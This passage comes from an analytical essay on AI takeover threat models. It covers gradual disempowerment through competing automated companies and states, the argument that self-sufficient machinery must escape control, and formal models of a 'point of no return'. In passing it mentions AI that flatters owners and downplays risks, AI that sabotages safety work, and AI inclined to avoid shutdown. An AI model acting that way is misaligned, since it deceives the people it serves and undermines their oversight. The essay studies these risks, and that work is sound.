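Another reply is that companies have owners, who do not want to die. In the discussion under Critch's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how automated companies that served their shareholders could end up harming them. An automated chief executive that did what the owners wanted could explain the danger to the board. It could also keep investing as efficiently as its rivals while letting the owners decide how to use the proceeds. If it did neither, he argued, it would be *misaligned*, meaning it did not do what its owners wanted, and the obvious remedy would be to build AI that did.

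Critch answered that the automated executive might begin by consulting the board regularly. The meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would tell the executive to act without them more and more often, even after it warned them that its decisions would then suit them less well. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none would dare to stop first.

He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But the multiplication applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. A company that drifted 1 per cent further from its owners' wishes each month would be about 11 per cent off after a year, and if the owners corrected it every year, it would never drift much further than that.

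Christiano sees a standard example of misalignment in an AI that keeps a company's directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. That seems right for a single company whose owners could afford to slow it down, but Critch's case is stronger when they could not. If stopping while others continued would bankrupt the company, an AI that served the board perfectly might correctly advise it to carry on.

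The owners could escape this trap by agreeing to stop together. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this should be feasible, since a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and if they had truthful AI advisers, they would know what was coming. The post also points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines, unless AI systems can own property.

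The post therefore expects a small group of people to hold most of the power. It estimates that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than humanity as a whole losing control to AI systems that do what their owners want. The figure is only a guess, but the argument behind it is convincing. Even if the estimate is right, it offers little comfort to people outside the small group. If twelve owners could halt the world's factories and chose not to, industry would still be under human control, but the other eight billion people could not stop it.

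In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors responds that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to negotiate such an agreement. The author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The author is unsure whether these problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

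The blog post also questions whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for years, as the paper's argument seems to require. It argues that companies would put millions of AI systems to work on the problem, and that those systems would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of danger. But the post adds that the problem could last if people gained an advantage from AI that flattered them and played down distant risks, because those who insisted on truthful AI might then become a shrinking minority.

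### How quickly would thriftier competitors win?

People spend some of their income on food, heating and holidays, whereas a company with no purpose except growth can reinvest everything. Critch argues that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also care about something else. Christiano replied that such entities would win only very slowly. He wrote that if the average owner saved 99 per cent of income and another saved 95 per cent, the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

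The sum actually comes out more in his favour. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner saves, the second owner keeps this fraction of the original share:

10,000<sup>(0.95/0.99) − 1</sup> ≈ 0.69

The share therefore falls by 31 per cent. It would halve only if the economy grew about 28-million-fold.

The result depends on people saving nearly as much as the machines do. An owner who saved only 20 per cent of income, about as much as Americans do now, would keep less than a thousandth of the original share after the same 10,000-fold growth. Christiano answers that people need not consume a fixed fraction of a growing income. Once the economy had grown 100-fold, 5 per cent of its output would be five times the world's entire output today.

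The difficulty is getting to that point. Imagine two countries whose automated industries each produce 100 units a year and could double their output every year by reinvesting all of it. One country uses 80 units a year to keep its people at their present standard of living and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything.

| Years | Output of the country that supports its people | Output of the country that reinvests everything | First as a share of second |
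|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 120 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 160 | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 240 | 800 | 30% |
| 5 | 720 | 3,200 | 23% |
| 10 | 20,560 | 102,400 | 20% |

The first country falls far behind within three years, then loses little more ground. Christiano is therefore right that supporting people is a very small burden in the long run, but the early disadvantage is not tiny, as Critch argues. The example exaggerates the gap, because a country can't reinvest everything without letting its people starve. If the second country used 40 units a year to support its people, the first would end up a third of the second's size instead of a fifth.

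A country can fall behind without losing control. With a fifth of its neighbour's industry, it can still be rich and govern itself, as many small countries do now. It is in danger if the neighbour attacks, or if it stops supporting its people because it fears an attack. Christiano likewise thought such competition would do most of its harm through war or insecure property, and he wanted more attention to treaties that might prevent this. He added that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than this competition would take from low savers. In Critch's third story, however, the companies move to countries with looser rules, and they could escape taxes in the same way.

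Critch also worried that people who wanted to keep up would invest in the most ruthless companies or copy them, which would help those companies spread. Christiano asked what had made the ruthless companies more successful in the first place. For example, a firm that shared its discoveries with foreign rivals to increase total production would lose out to one that sold them for profit. Critch thought companies might find it easier to agree on simple aims such as production than on complicated human ones, but he did not give a concrete case in which this would let them overwhelm the people they worked for.

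### An economy without customers

If machines did all the work and nobody earned a wage, companies might seem to have no reason to produce anything. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had already considered this problem in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Critch credits him with the term "ascended economy", which means a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard human values.

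Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines and software, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. It used to sell batteries for cars, including those of parents driving their children to football, but now it sells them only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company went the same way, the economy could go on building mines, railways and robot factories and show the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

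Nothing rules this out physically, since industry in von Neumann's model grows fastest when it reinvests everything. It is harder to explain how such an economy would come about. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, so that the two could trade with each other forever. But he doubts anyone would set this up on purpose, because the first companies must sell to people, the next ones must sell to those companies, and so on. Even a long chain should lead back to something a person wants.

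Alexander allows that it could happen by accident. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each served the next slightly imperfectly, the mine might end up doing something quite different from what anyone wanted. For example, if each layer passed on 99 per cent of what the customer wanted, only about 37 per cent would reach the mine. Alexander also mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until they raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. That loop changed only a number on a website, whereas a loop that produced steel and robots would need land and electricity, and if people owned these, they would expect to be paid in something they could use.

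In Critch's story, the companies at first sell human customers enormous quantities of cheap goods. They stop needing these customers only after learning to supply one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a later paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which describes a closed loop of production that no longer needs human consumption as an incentive. This explains how the companies could do without human customers, but not why their owners would stop collecting the profits and spending them. For that to happen, the owners would still have to lose control in one of the ways Critch and Christiano disagreed about.

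Governments may be a more plausible source of demand than accidental loops. During the Second World War, the United States stopped making cars for civilians and spent roughly two-fifths of its output on the war at the peak, while its industry grew rapidly. A government that feared its neighbours could likewise keep buying steel, robots and power stations for as long as the rivalry lasted, even after most households had lost their wages.

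### Competition between states

The argument may therefore be strongest when applied to states. A government can take away the licence or factory of a company that ignores a ban, but no authority can reliably enforce a ban on a major power. If one country let machines make decisions in its factories and army faster than people could check them, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

In the 2021 discussion, another participant argued that the great powers would probably step in if their AI advisers told them the truth. They regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Together, the US and China might be able to force a slowdown, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. Critch responded that there was a 10 per cent or greater chance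 this century that two or more societies would race each other until people died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3 per cent at most.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to think governments could limit automated industry, and some reason to doubt it. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other enough to build tens of thousands before they agreed to deep cuts. Industry would probably be harder to limit because an automated factory, unlike a missile, pays for itself and helps to build the next one. Governments would have to give up that growth because of a danger that some of them might not believe in, and trust their rivals to do the same.

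## Would self-sufficient machinery necessarily displace human life?

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that self-sufficient machinery would eventually kill everyone, even if governments came to trust one another and agreed to let only AI systems that cared about people run their industries. He argues that no AI could stop its own machinery from evolving, and that the machinery would come to create conditions that suit machines and kill people. He and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained much of his work to AI safety researchers, call this argument *substrate-needs convergence*. A substrate is the physical material a thing is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the argument, concludes that the only safe course is not to build such AI.

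### How machinery could evolve

Self-sufficient machinery has to keep replacing its parts, and some replacements will differ from the originals. Robots fit a different pump, programs learn from new data, and factories copy whatever seems to work. For example, the program running a chip plant's ventilation might learn to release fumes slightly earlier. The filters would then last longer and the plant would stop less often, so other plants would copy the program. Each plant would release only a little more pollution, and nobody would have chosen dirtier air. But thousands of such changes might add up to an atmosphere that people can't tolerate, even though it doesn't harm the chips.

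This differs from the better-known idea of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems might plan to build more computers. With instrumental convergence, the danger comes from the AI's plans, so giving it better goals should help. Landry and Ellen think good goals would not be enough because the ventilation program has no plans for the air outside.

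Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, with Ellen's help but without endorsing it. It assumes a superintelligent AI that can maintain itself and shape world events, and treats that AI as a population of parts, not a single mind. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
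3. Because of these effects, some parts come to favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that best serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
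8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machinery therefore expands until it destroys all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since no sensor is perfect and every model leaves something out. The fourth needs a qualification, because selection requires inheritance. If wear happens to make a pump more useful, later pumps won't inherit the change as long as the factory builds them from the original drawing. Programs, settings and designs do pass from one machine to another, so selection could act on those.

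Petillo compares the parts that favour growth to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. Ellen points out that a change in the machinery, unlike a cancer, need not harm its host. Releasing fumes early helps the chip plant and hurts only people, so the rest of the machinery loses nothing by keeping the change. Checks that protect people use time and energy, so selection would favour plants that dropped them.

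### Why 500 years?

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could do the same. Ellen gives several reasons why machinery would be faster. It would start with working programs and factories instead of from nothing. Standard hardware lets a new program spread without anyone rebuilding the machines that run it. Factories can make new parts in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up. The Earth is also much further from what would suit machines than from what suits people, so machinery would have more to change.

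These are mostly good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't imply any particular number. The last one could even be a reason to expect the opposite, since a larger change to the planet might take longer.

Suppose, as a simple model, that one program in a million has a quirk that makes it spread 1 per cent faster than its rivals in each generation of copies. If nothing removes the quirk, about half of all programs will have it after 1,400 generations. That takes roughly 116 years if a generation lasts a month, and 1,400 years if it lasts a year. Five hundred years is therefore not absurd, but these figures are for the spread of one quirk, and the argument depends on enough quirks spreading to make the planet uninhabitable.

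### Has anyone proved that control must fail?

The whole argument depends on the fifth step, which Ellen also calls the main crux. Petillo accepts that the conclusion would not follow if an AI could remove harmful changes as fast as they spread.

Petillo offers an intuition instead of the proof. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' random motions average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, small errors in the starting positions grow exponentially, so long-range predictions fail. Petillo suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, an AI could not control the effects of its own actions.

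People often control things they can't predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope circles an unstable point in the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth, where small errors would eventually carry it away. Its operators keep it there by measuring its path and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. A controller needs to notice a deviation while it is still small enough to correct, which is much easier than predicting everything.

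Landry's side has sometimes claimed far more than an intuition. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of his work, describes lasting alignment of this kind as "strictly impossible". Landry has written out his reasoning in computer programs and a specialised analytical language. But *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project Ellen leads, acknowledges that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation.

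The project's "hashiness" model came out of about eight hours of conversation between Landry and Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked for many years at Oxford. A hash function scrambles information so thoroughly that changing one letter of the input changes the output unpredictably. Sandberg proposed studying simple mathematical stand-ins for an AI and its controller to find out how much scrambling a controller can handle. A controller can test parts one at a time if they are independent, but if their effects are thoroughly scrambled together, it may have to test every combination. Ashby expected his homeostat to have a similar difficulty with closely linked variables.

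Such a model could prove that control fails in a scrambled enough world, but someone would still have to show that industry is that scrambled. Engineers work hard to prevent this by building machines from parts they can test separately.

Landry also appeals to an established result in computer science, that no program can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. But a controller does not have to judge every possible program, because it can allow only those simple enough to check. Landry answers that a machine that learns could turn into practically any program. Its designers can, however, limit what it learns.

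Formal work has been slow to appear. In July 2025, LessWrong's *Limits to Control*, a page on this field of research, still listed impossibility theorems among the things researchers hoped to discover. The reading list for HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, held that June, described a paper by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. Since then, nobody appears to have published a proof of the fifth step or a simulation of the whole process.

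### Do small errors add up?

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objects that small errors need not build up into a disaster. The commenter argues that people already run complicated systems with very few failures, and that an AI could keep a margin for error and devote extra resources to backups.

The model of the spreading quirk supports this objection. If a program spreads 1 per cent faster than its rivals, a controller can stop it by removing 1 per cent of its copies each generation. Even a program that doubled its share every generation would die out if the controller removed more than half of its copies each time. Limited control is enough in these cases, and sometimes very little is needed, as long as the controller can recognise the harmful copies.

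Ellen replies that correction itself selects for changes that escape it, as an antibiotic leaves behind the bacteria it cannot kill. Another defender of the argument cites Boeing. After two 737 Max crashes, the company and its regulators had every reason to be careful, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 Max in flight. So a controller can miss something even when it is looking hard. But this missed error did not lead to an endless series of worse ones. The passengers survived, regulators grounded similar aircraft, and airlines found loose bolts on some of them.

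Sandberg described a mathematical reason for optimism in Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, an interview from July 2025. Von Neumann showed that a reliable machine can consist of unreliable parts if several of them do the same job and the majority decides. If each of three parts errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is wrong is

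3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>.

If three parts each err independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong about once in 3,400 times. Taking the majority of three such groups reduces this to about once in 3.8 million. This assumes that the vote counting never fails. If it can fail, the method works only when the parts are more reliable than some threshold. Sandberg thinks AI systems might cross a similar threshold within a few years, although he says nobody knows where it is.

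Voting does not help if the parts share a weakness, as identical AI managers would. It therefore protects against random faults much better than against effects that nobody thought to measure.

Other writers disagree about whether adding controls helps. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "control paradox", in which each technical control may make the system more complex and harder to supervise, while the AI changes faster than its controllers can respond. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds no compelling reason why AI must be incomprehensible or uncontrollable, and suggests building it from structures that people can inspect and modify. Neither paper comes close to settling the fifth step, but the second suggests that the difficulty depends on the design.

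### Exact copies

Computers can check their copies far more reliably than cells can check their genes. For example, they can calculate a *checksum*, a short number that depends on everything in a file. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error leaves the number unchanged is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. Machines could regularly compare checksums and switch off any computer whose software had changed, so random damage would hardly ever spread.

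Ellen accepts that this works for individual bits, but not that it works for neural networks that make mistakes or factories that affect one another in unexpected ways. A checksum can confirm that the ventilation program hasn't changed since yesterday, but not that it is harmless. The program also has to change to learn, and Petillo argues that an AI that could not learn would be of little use.

Petillo's argument seems hasty, because an AI could learn some things and keep others fixed. The AI could use checksums to protect its goals and inspection programs while it experimented with pumps and filters. The argument would then have to show that changes in the pumps and filters alone could defeat the inspection programs.

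### Design against selection

Many AI researchers find the argument implausible because natural selection is slow and wasteful compared with deliberate design. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* agrees that a computer can run much better search methods, but replies that those methods have to run inside the machine, while evolution is a physical process that also happens outside it. Remmelt Ellen (2025) similarly argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that a controller works only with the information its computers process, while selection acts through every physical interaction between the machinery and its surroundings.

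Ellen compares the eye with the camera. Engineers developed the camera far more quickly than evolution developed the eye, and the eye has an awkward layout, with tissue in front of the part that detects light. But an eye cleans itself and can heal, because selection acted on everything that affected whether its owner survived, whereas an engineer improves only what somebody has thought of.

This comparison leaves out design's ability to take large steps. Sandberg points out that a species cannot easily evolve into another if the forms in between are worse, whereas engineers could go from balloons to aeroplanes. A team could design a data centre for a desert and have it running within months. An AI that discovered a harmful side effect could replace every machine that caused it, without waiting for better machines to outcompete them. Designers can therefore respond much faster than selection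 to the effects they detect, although selection covers more effects.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich examine a related argument, that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. A popular version, *The Selfish Machine*, argues that the crucial question is whether a machine evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. For now, people mostly choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. This is less reassuring for self-sufficient machinery, because people would no longer choose what gets copied, and domesticated animals can become feral within a few generations of escaping.

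### Could the machinery stop, or leave?

An AI that cared about people could work out Landry's argument for itself. Critics suggest that it might help people for twenty years and then shut down, or leave some essential jobs to people so that it never became self-sufficient. It might also rebuild itself from biological materials. Ellen agrees that the argument would then apply only to a limited extent, if at all.

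Petillo replies that an AI already at work across the world might notice the problem too late. If it then tried to shut down, the parts hardest to switch off would keep running. An AI that limited itself earlier might lose out to one whose makers had set no limits. This could well happen, but Petillo is no longer arguing that control is impossible. Petillo has conceded that a restrained AI could be safe, and now relies on the same competition between companies and states that Critch fears.

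Machines could also leave the Earth to people and work on the Moon or in orbit. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Even if most of the machinery left, any that stayed would not have to spend resources on leaving and could multiply. One critic responds with the example of India, where a religious rule has long protected cows that people could eat. Another reader points out that the rule is also economically useful, because it lets a family without land keep a cow that grazes elsewhere. The example shows that a rule can last for centuries despite an obvious temptation to break it, but it is weaker evidence that a rule would protect something that has no use.

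Leaving Earth would also have a practical drawback. Sandberg explains that a computer in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it, while one on Earth can warm the air or a lake. A flat radiator at 20 degrees Celsius emits about 420 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. The Earth's cool air and water therefore give machines a reason to stay, but people need that air and water too.

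### Do machines need a world without people?

The seventh step, that machines and living things need incompatible conditions, is less secure than Petillo suggests when he calls it uncontroversial. His example is silicon wafers, whose production requires deadly temperatures and chemicals. These conditions are confined to furnaces and sealed chambers, in buildings where people work. Ellen adds that machinery would benefit from less oxygen and water. Both corrode metal, but coating a machine or sealing it in a case is far easier than removing the oxygen from an atmosphere. A reader of Ellen's *Deconfusing AI and evolution* also doubts that claims about familiar hardware would hold for whatever hardware a future AI used.

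In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg describes Landry as arguing that technology must outcompete living things because it can thrive in a wider range of conditions. He finds this interesting but does not accept it outright. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls the technology and which goals guide what they build. Also, a robot that can work at 80 degrees does not need its surroundings to be that hot, so it has no reason to heat them.

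Machines could still kill people even if they did not need conditions that are deadly to humans. The dodo died out within a century of sailors landing on Mauritius, although the sailors did not need the island to be free of dodos.

### If control is possible but difficult

Landry and Ellen have not shown that self-sufficient machinery must kill everyone. But the weaker claim that such machinery would have no practical need to keep the Earth habitable still holds, so someone would have to keep it habitable on purpose. Haff's technosphere has to keep people alive because it depends on their work. Self-sufficient machinery would not, so goals, inspections and laws would have to protect people for as long as it existed.

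People would also have to govern a changing population of AI agents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that safely steering an evolving group of agents is a fundamentally different problem from controlling one fixed AI, because the group can cause problems that none of its members intended. A ventilation program might pass every test in one plant and still be dangerous when ten thousand plants ran it. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the air as well as the programs.

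Growth could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the machinery never evolved. Sandberg estimates that using 100 times as much energy as now would warm the planet by about one degree through waste heat alone, and that using 1,000 times as much would warm it by roughly ten. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but they would cover a great deal of land. An industry that doubled every year would grow 100-fold in less than seven years and 1,000-fold in ten, so whoever directed it would have to halt its growth on Earth quite early.

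Heat is easy to measure, but other harms can go unnoticed for decades. Chemists introduced the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer around 1930, believing them harmless, and nobody identified the danger until 1974. If an industry that doubled every year made a similar mistake, its emissions of the harmful substance could grow a thousandfold in a decade.

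## What exactly would a "point of no return" be?

If industry does harm that nobody notices for decades, people may find out too late to change its course. Writers on AI often call this passing a "point of no return". The phrase comes from aviation, where the point is simple to calculate. Suppose an aeroplane has fuel for ten hours, flies out at 500 kilometres an hour, and would fly home against the wind at 400. The pilot must turn round within about four hours and 27 minutes to get back.

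Even this answer depends on what counts as a return. With an island airfield along the way, the pilot could turn back later, but would only get as far as the island. A tanker that could refuel the aeroplane in flight would remove the limit. A pilot who insisted on landing with an hour's fuel to spare would have to turn back after four hours.

A "point of no return" for industry has no definite meaning until someone specifies what people would return to, who would act, how long they would have and what harm they would accept. People might want back the industry of 2026, with all its jobs, or only the ability to change what industry does. That ability matters more, because people who had it could decide for themselves whether to bring back the industry of 2026. The United States and China, acting together under a treaty, could achieve things that a single mine owner couldn't. People who needed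 thirty years to rebuild hand-run farms might have only enough food for one year. An army could stop almost any power station today by bombing it, but a government might rule that out if hospitals needed the power.

### Four boxes and some arrows

A country's industry could be in any of four states, with machines doing nearly all the work in each. In the first, people can stop or redirect any plant, and they keep crews who could run it by hand. In the second, they can still stop the plants, but the crews have retired. In the third, they can't stop anything, though they own some old plants outside the system. In the fourth, those old plants have rusted away.

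If nobody acts, the country drifts from each box to the next. Two more arrows show how people could return it to box 1 from box 2 or box 3, but no arrow leads out of box 4. From box 2, the return takes ten years of training new crews, and from box 3, it takes twenty years of rebuilding with the old plants.

We can mark boxes 1 and 2, where people can still change course. A state is past the point of no return if no available sequence of actions leads from it to a marked box. To find such states, we start with the marked boxes, keep adding any box from which people can reach one already included, and see which boxes are left out at the end. This adds box 3 but not box 4, so people in box 3 have lost control of industry without passing the point of no return.

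Different assumptions change the drawing. If the old plants would rust away within fifteen years, the rebuilding could not finish in time, and box 3 would be past the point of no return too. If one company owned the plants, the arrow out of box 3 would exist only for that company. People who refused to accept the hardship of rebuilding would have to erase the arrow. Anyone who wanted the industry of 2026 back would have to add a box for it, perhaps with no arrow leading to it.

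### Viability theory

In the mathematical version, the boxes become points in a space and the arrows become directions in which the system can move. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory* for problems of this kind. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) had in mind systems such as economies, where nobody can foresee how the surroundings will change or write down all the laws. Viability theory is used to find any path that stays within given limits at every moment, whereas standard control theory is used to find the best path and fix it at the start.

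Write x for the state of the system and u for whatever people do at each moment, so that

dx/dt = f(x, u).

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) gives two definitions that are enough to locate a point of no return. The *viability kernel* of a set of states contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system inside the set forever. The *capture basin* of a target contains every state from which some course of action reaches the target in a finite time.

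Industry is past the point of no return when people can't change its course and nothing they do can restore their ability to change it. Formally, such a state lies outside the capture basin of K, where K is the set of states in which people can change industry's course.

This definition would count a return that lasted one afternoon. A stricter definition makes the target the viability kernel of K, the part of K from which people can keep their ability to change course for as long as they like. Under it, people can pass the point of no return while they are still in charge, like a crew that can steer left or right but is too close to a waterfall to row away. At worst the kernel is empty, and K is what Aubin, in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, calls a repeller, a set that every path leaves sooner or later.

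People may get little practice at choosing well before the choice matters. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake and a neighbouring farm. Well inside the viability kernel, any action is safe for the moment. At the edge, people must choose an action that keeps them inside, and once they are outside, no action can keep the lake and farm within their limits. A government could likewise follow a careless policy for years without consequences, and then have very little time to change it.

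Aubin describes reaching the limits as a crisis that people can resolve either by finding an action that turns the system back or by widening the limits. Widening the limits is sometimes sensible, but it can also disguise a loss of control. For example, people who could no longer close a factory might decide that it was enough to choose the colour of its products.

### A boat on a river

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, turn these definitions into a map. They picture humanity in a boat on a river that is sunny in some places and dark in others. The boat drifts unless people row, and some currents are too strong to row against. In their work the sun stands for acceptable environmental and living conditions. The same map works if it stands for people's ability to change industry's course:

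| Region | On the river | In industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | The boat stays in the sun without rowing | People keep control without trying |
| Glade | People can row to a shelter through the sun | Control takes effort, but people can reach a state where it doesn't |
| Lake | People can row for ever to stay in the sun, or reach a shelter through the dark | To make control secure, people must first give it up for a while |
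| Backwater | People can stay in the sun only by rowing for ever | People must always guard their control |
| Eddy | The boat can return to the sun repeatedly but never stay | People keep regaining control and losing it |
| Abyss | The boat will end up in the dark for good | People may still have control, but nothing they do will preserve it |
| Trench | The boat is in the dark with no way out | People have lost control for good |

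A boat can move between the first three regions. After that it can only go down the list, from backwater to eddy to abyss to trench, so the river has several points of no return. Under the looser definition, only trenches are past the point of no return, while the stricter one also includes eddies and abysses.

Entering a backwater is also irreversible, although people stay in the sun. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which people control every detail of nature. They can never stop managing it, because the ecosystem has changed too much to sustain itself. Something similar could happen with industry. If it no longer depended on workers, people would have to work deliberately to keep their influence over it. They would have to do this forever if they could not make industry depend on them again. Self-sufficiency might therefore take people past one point of no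 return while leaving them in control.

Heitzig and colleagues require that a route back still work under small disturbances, so a plan that works only if nothing goes wrong doesn't count. Kittel and colleagues drop this condition because it rarely matters in computer models. The condition would matter a great deal in a real attempt to regain control of an industry.

The region a boat is in also depends on how hard people can row. Heitzig and colleagues show this with a simple model of Easter Island, where people live off a forest. Conditions count as acceptable if the population is large enough and isn't shrinking too fast. In one version, islanders who can double their harvesting rate when they need to can return to acceptable conditions again and again, though they can't stay there. If they can raise the rate by only 40 per cent, every starting point leads to permanent failure. So an island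 with the same forest and population is past the point of no return in the second case but, by the looser definition, not in the first.

### Tipping and hysteresis

A point of no return is different from a *tipping point*, though people often confuse the two. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt changes in the climate and other systems, defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. This definition is meant to include changes that people could reverse.

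The difference is easiest to see in a short equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x<sup>3</sup>

Let x stand for the degree of automation, on a scale where −1 means people do most of the work and 1 means machines do. Let r stand for the pressure to automate, such as the wages an owner would save. A negative r is pressure against automating, such as a heavy tax on robots. The x term makes automation reinforce itself, as it might if robot makers became cheaper as they grew. The x<sup>3</sup> term limits this reinforcement.

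With no pressure either way, industry can settle at −1 or at 1. Suppose it starts at −1 and the pressure rises slowly. The low state creeps upwards until r passes 0.385, where it vanishes, and industry moves all the way to the high state. If the pressure then falls again, industry does not go back the way it came:

| Pressure (r), in order | Where industry settles (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 |
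| 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 |

This is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change takes a larger push than causing it. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 was enough to automate industry. To reverse that, people have to bring r below −0.385, a change almost eight times as large. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) uses thresholds of the same size for parts of the climate, with rising temperature in place of the pressure to automate.

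Hysteresis makes a return difficult but not impossible, and whether people can manage it depends on how far they can lower the pressure, r. Suppose industry is partway between the two states when people start to resist. If they can only remove the pressure, so that r is 0, they succeed as long as x is still below 0. If they can bring r down to −0.2, they succeed up to x = 0.21, and at −0.3 they succeed up to x = 0.34. If they can bring r below −0.385, they can return from any value of x, so there is no point of no return.

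For a while after r passes 0.385, removing the pressure is still enough to bring industry back. Suppose that one unit of time is a year and the pressure jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. Industry would then take about 16 years to climb from −0.79 to 0, and people who removed the pressure within that time would bring it back. If the pressure jumped to 0.5 instead, they would have only about four years.

Climate researchers call such a temporary crossing a safe overshoot. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, start from an earlier rule for small, slow crossings, which are safe if

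σMD<sup>2</sup> < 16.

Here M is how far the pressure goes past the threshold, D is how long it stays there, and σ is a constant that depends on the system. If a crossing can safely last at most ten years, one four times as large can safely last at most five. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) warns that the rule applies only to shallow crossings and that the safe range is substantially smaller than researchers had expected.

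The speed of a change can matter as well as its size. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, study a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the animals thrive. If it rises too fast, the plants become overgrown and hard to eat, and the animals die out, even though the same final growth rate could have supported them. If industry behaved like this, no fixed level of automation would mark the point of no return, because the same increase might be harmless over fifty years but ruinous over five.

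O'Keeffe and Wieczorek then ask when reversing the pressure would still save a system that was about to tip. They use "points of return" for the combinations of size and speed where it would, and "points of no return" for those where it wouldn't. In some models they also find "points of return tipping", where the reversal tips a system that would otherwise have been safe. A government that abruptly shut down automated farms to regain control might do something similar if the shutdown caused a famine and the government then lost power.

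Nobody has measured r or x for a real industry. The equation assumes that industry has two stable states with a gap between them, which nobody has shown either. The equation is still a good reason to ask, before calling a change irreversible, how hard and for how long people could push.

### Five different events

Writers often use "point of no return" to mean different events. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it as the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He argues that this could happen years before AI systems have political control of anything, and that people planning their careers should care about the earlier date. Someone who spends six years earning a doctorate to work on AI safety would finish too late if the point came in year four.

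Kokotajlo gives three examples of a point of no return. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and is keeping it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers are about to release their own. In the second, much weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that there is too much opposition to slowing their development. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and it has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. In all three cases, people still run the world, and most of them would notice nothing unusual on the day the point was passed.

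His definition specifies who would act. It concerns a particular group of people with a certain amount of influence, so it is practical for that group but less suitable for everyone else. For example, a few hundred researchers might lose all hope of affecting AI while two presidents could still agree to restrict it.

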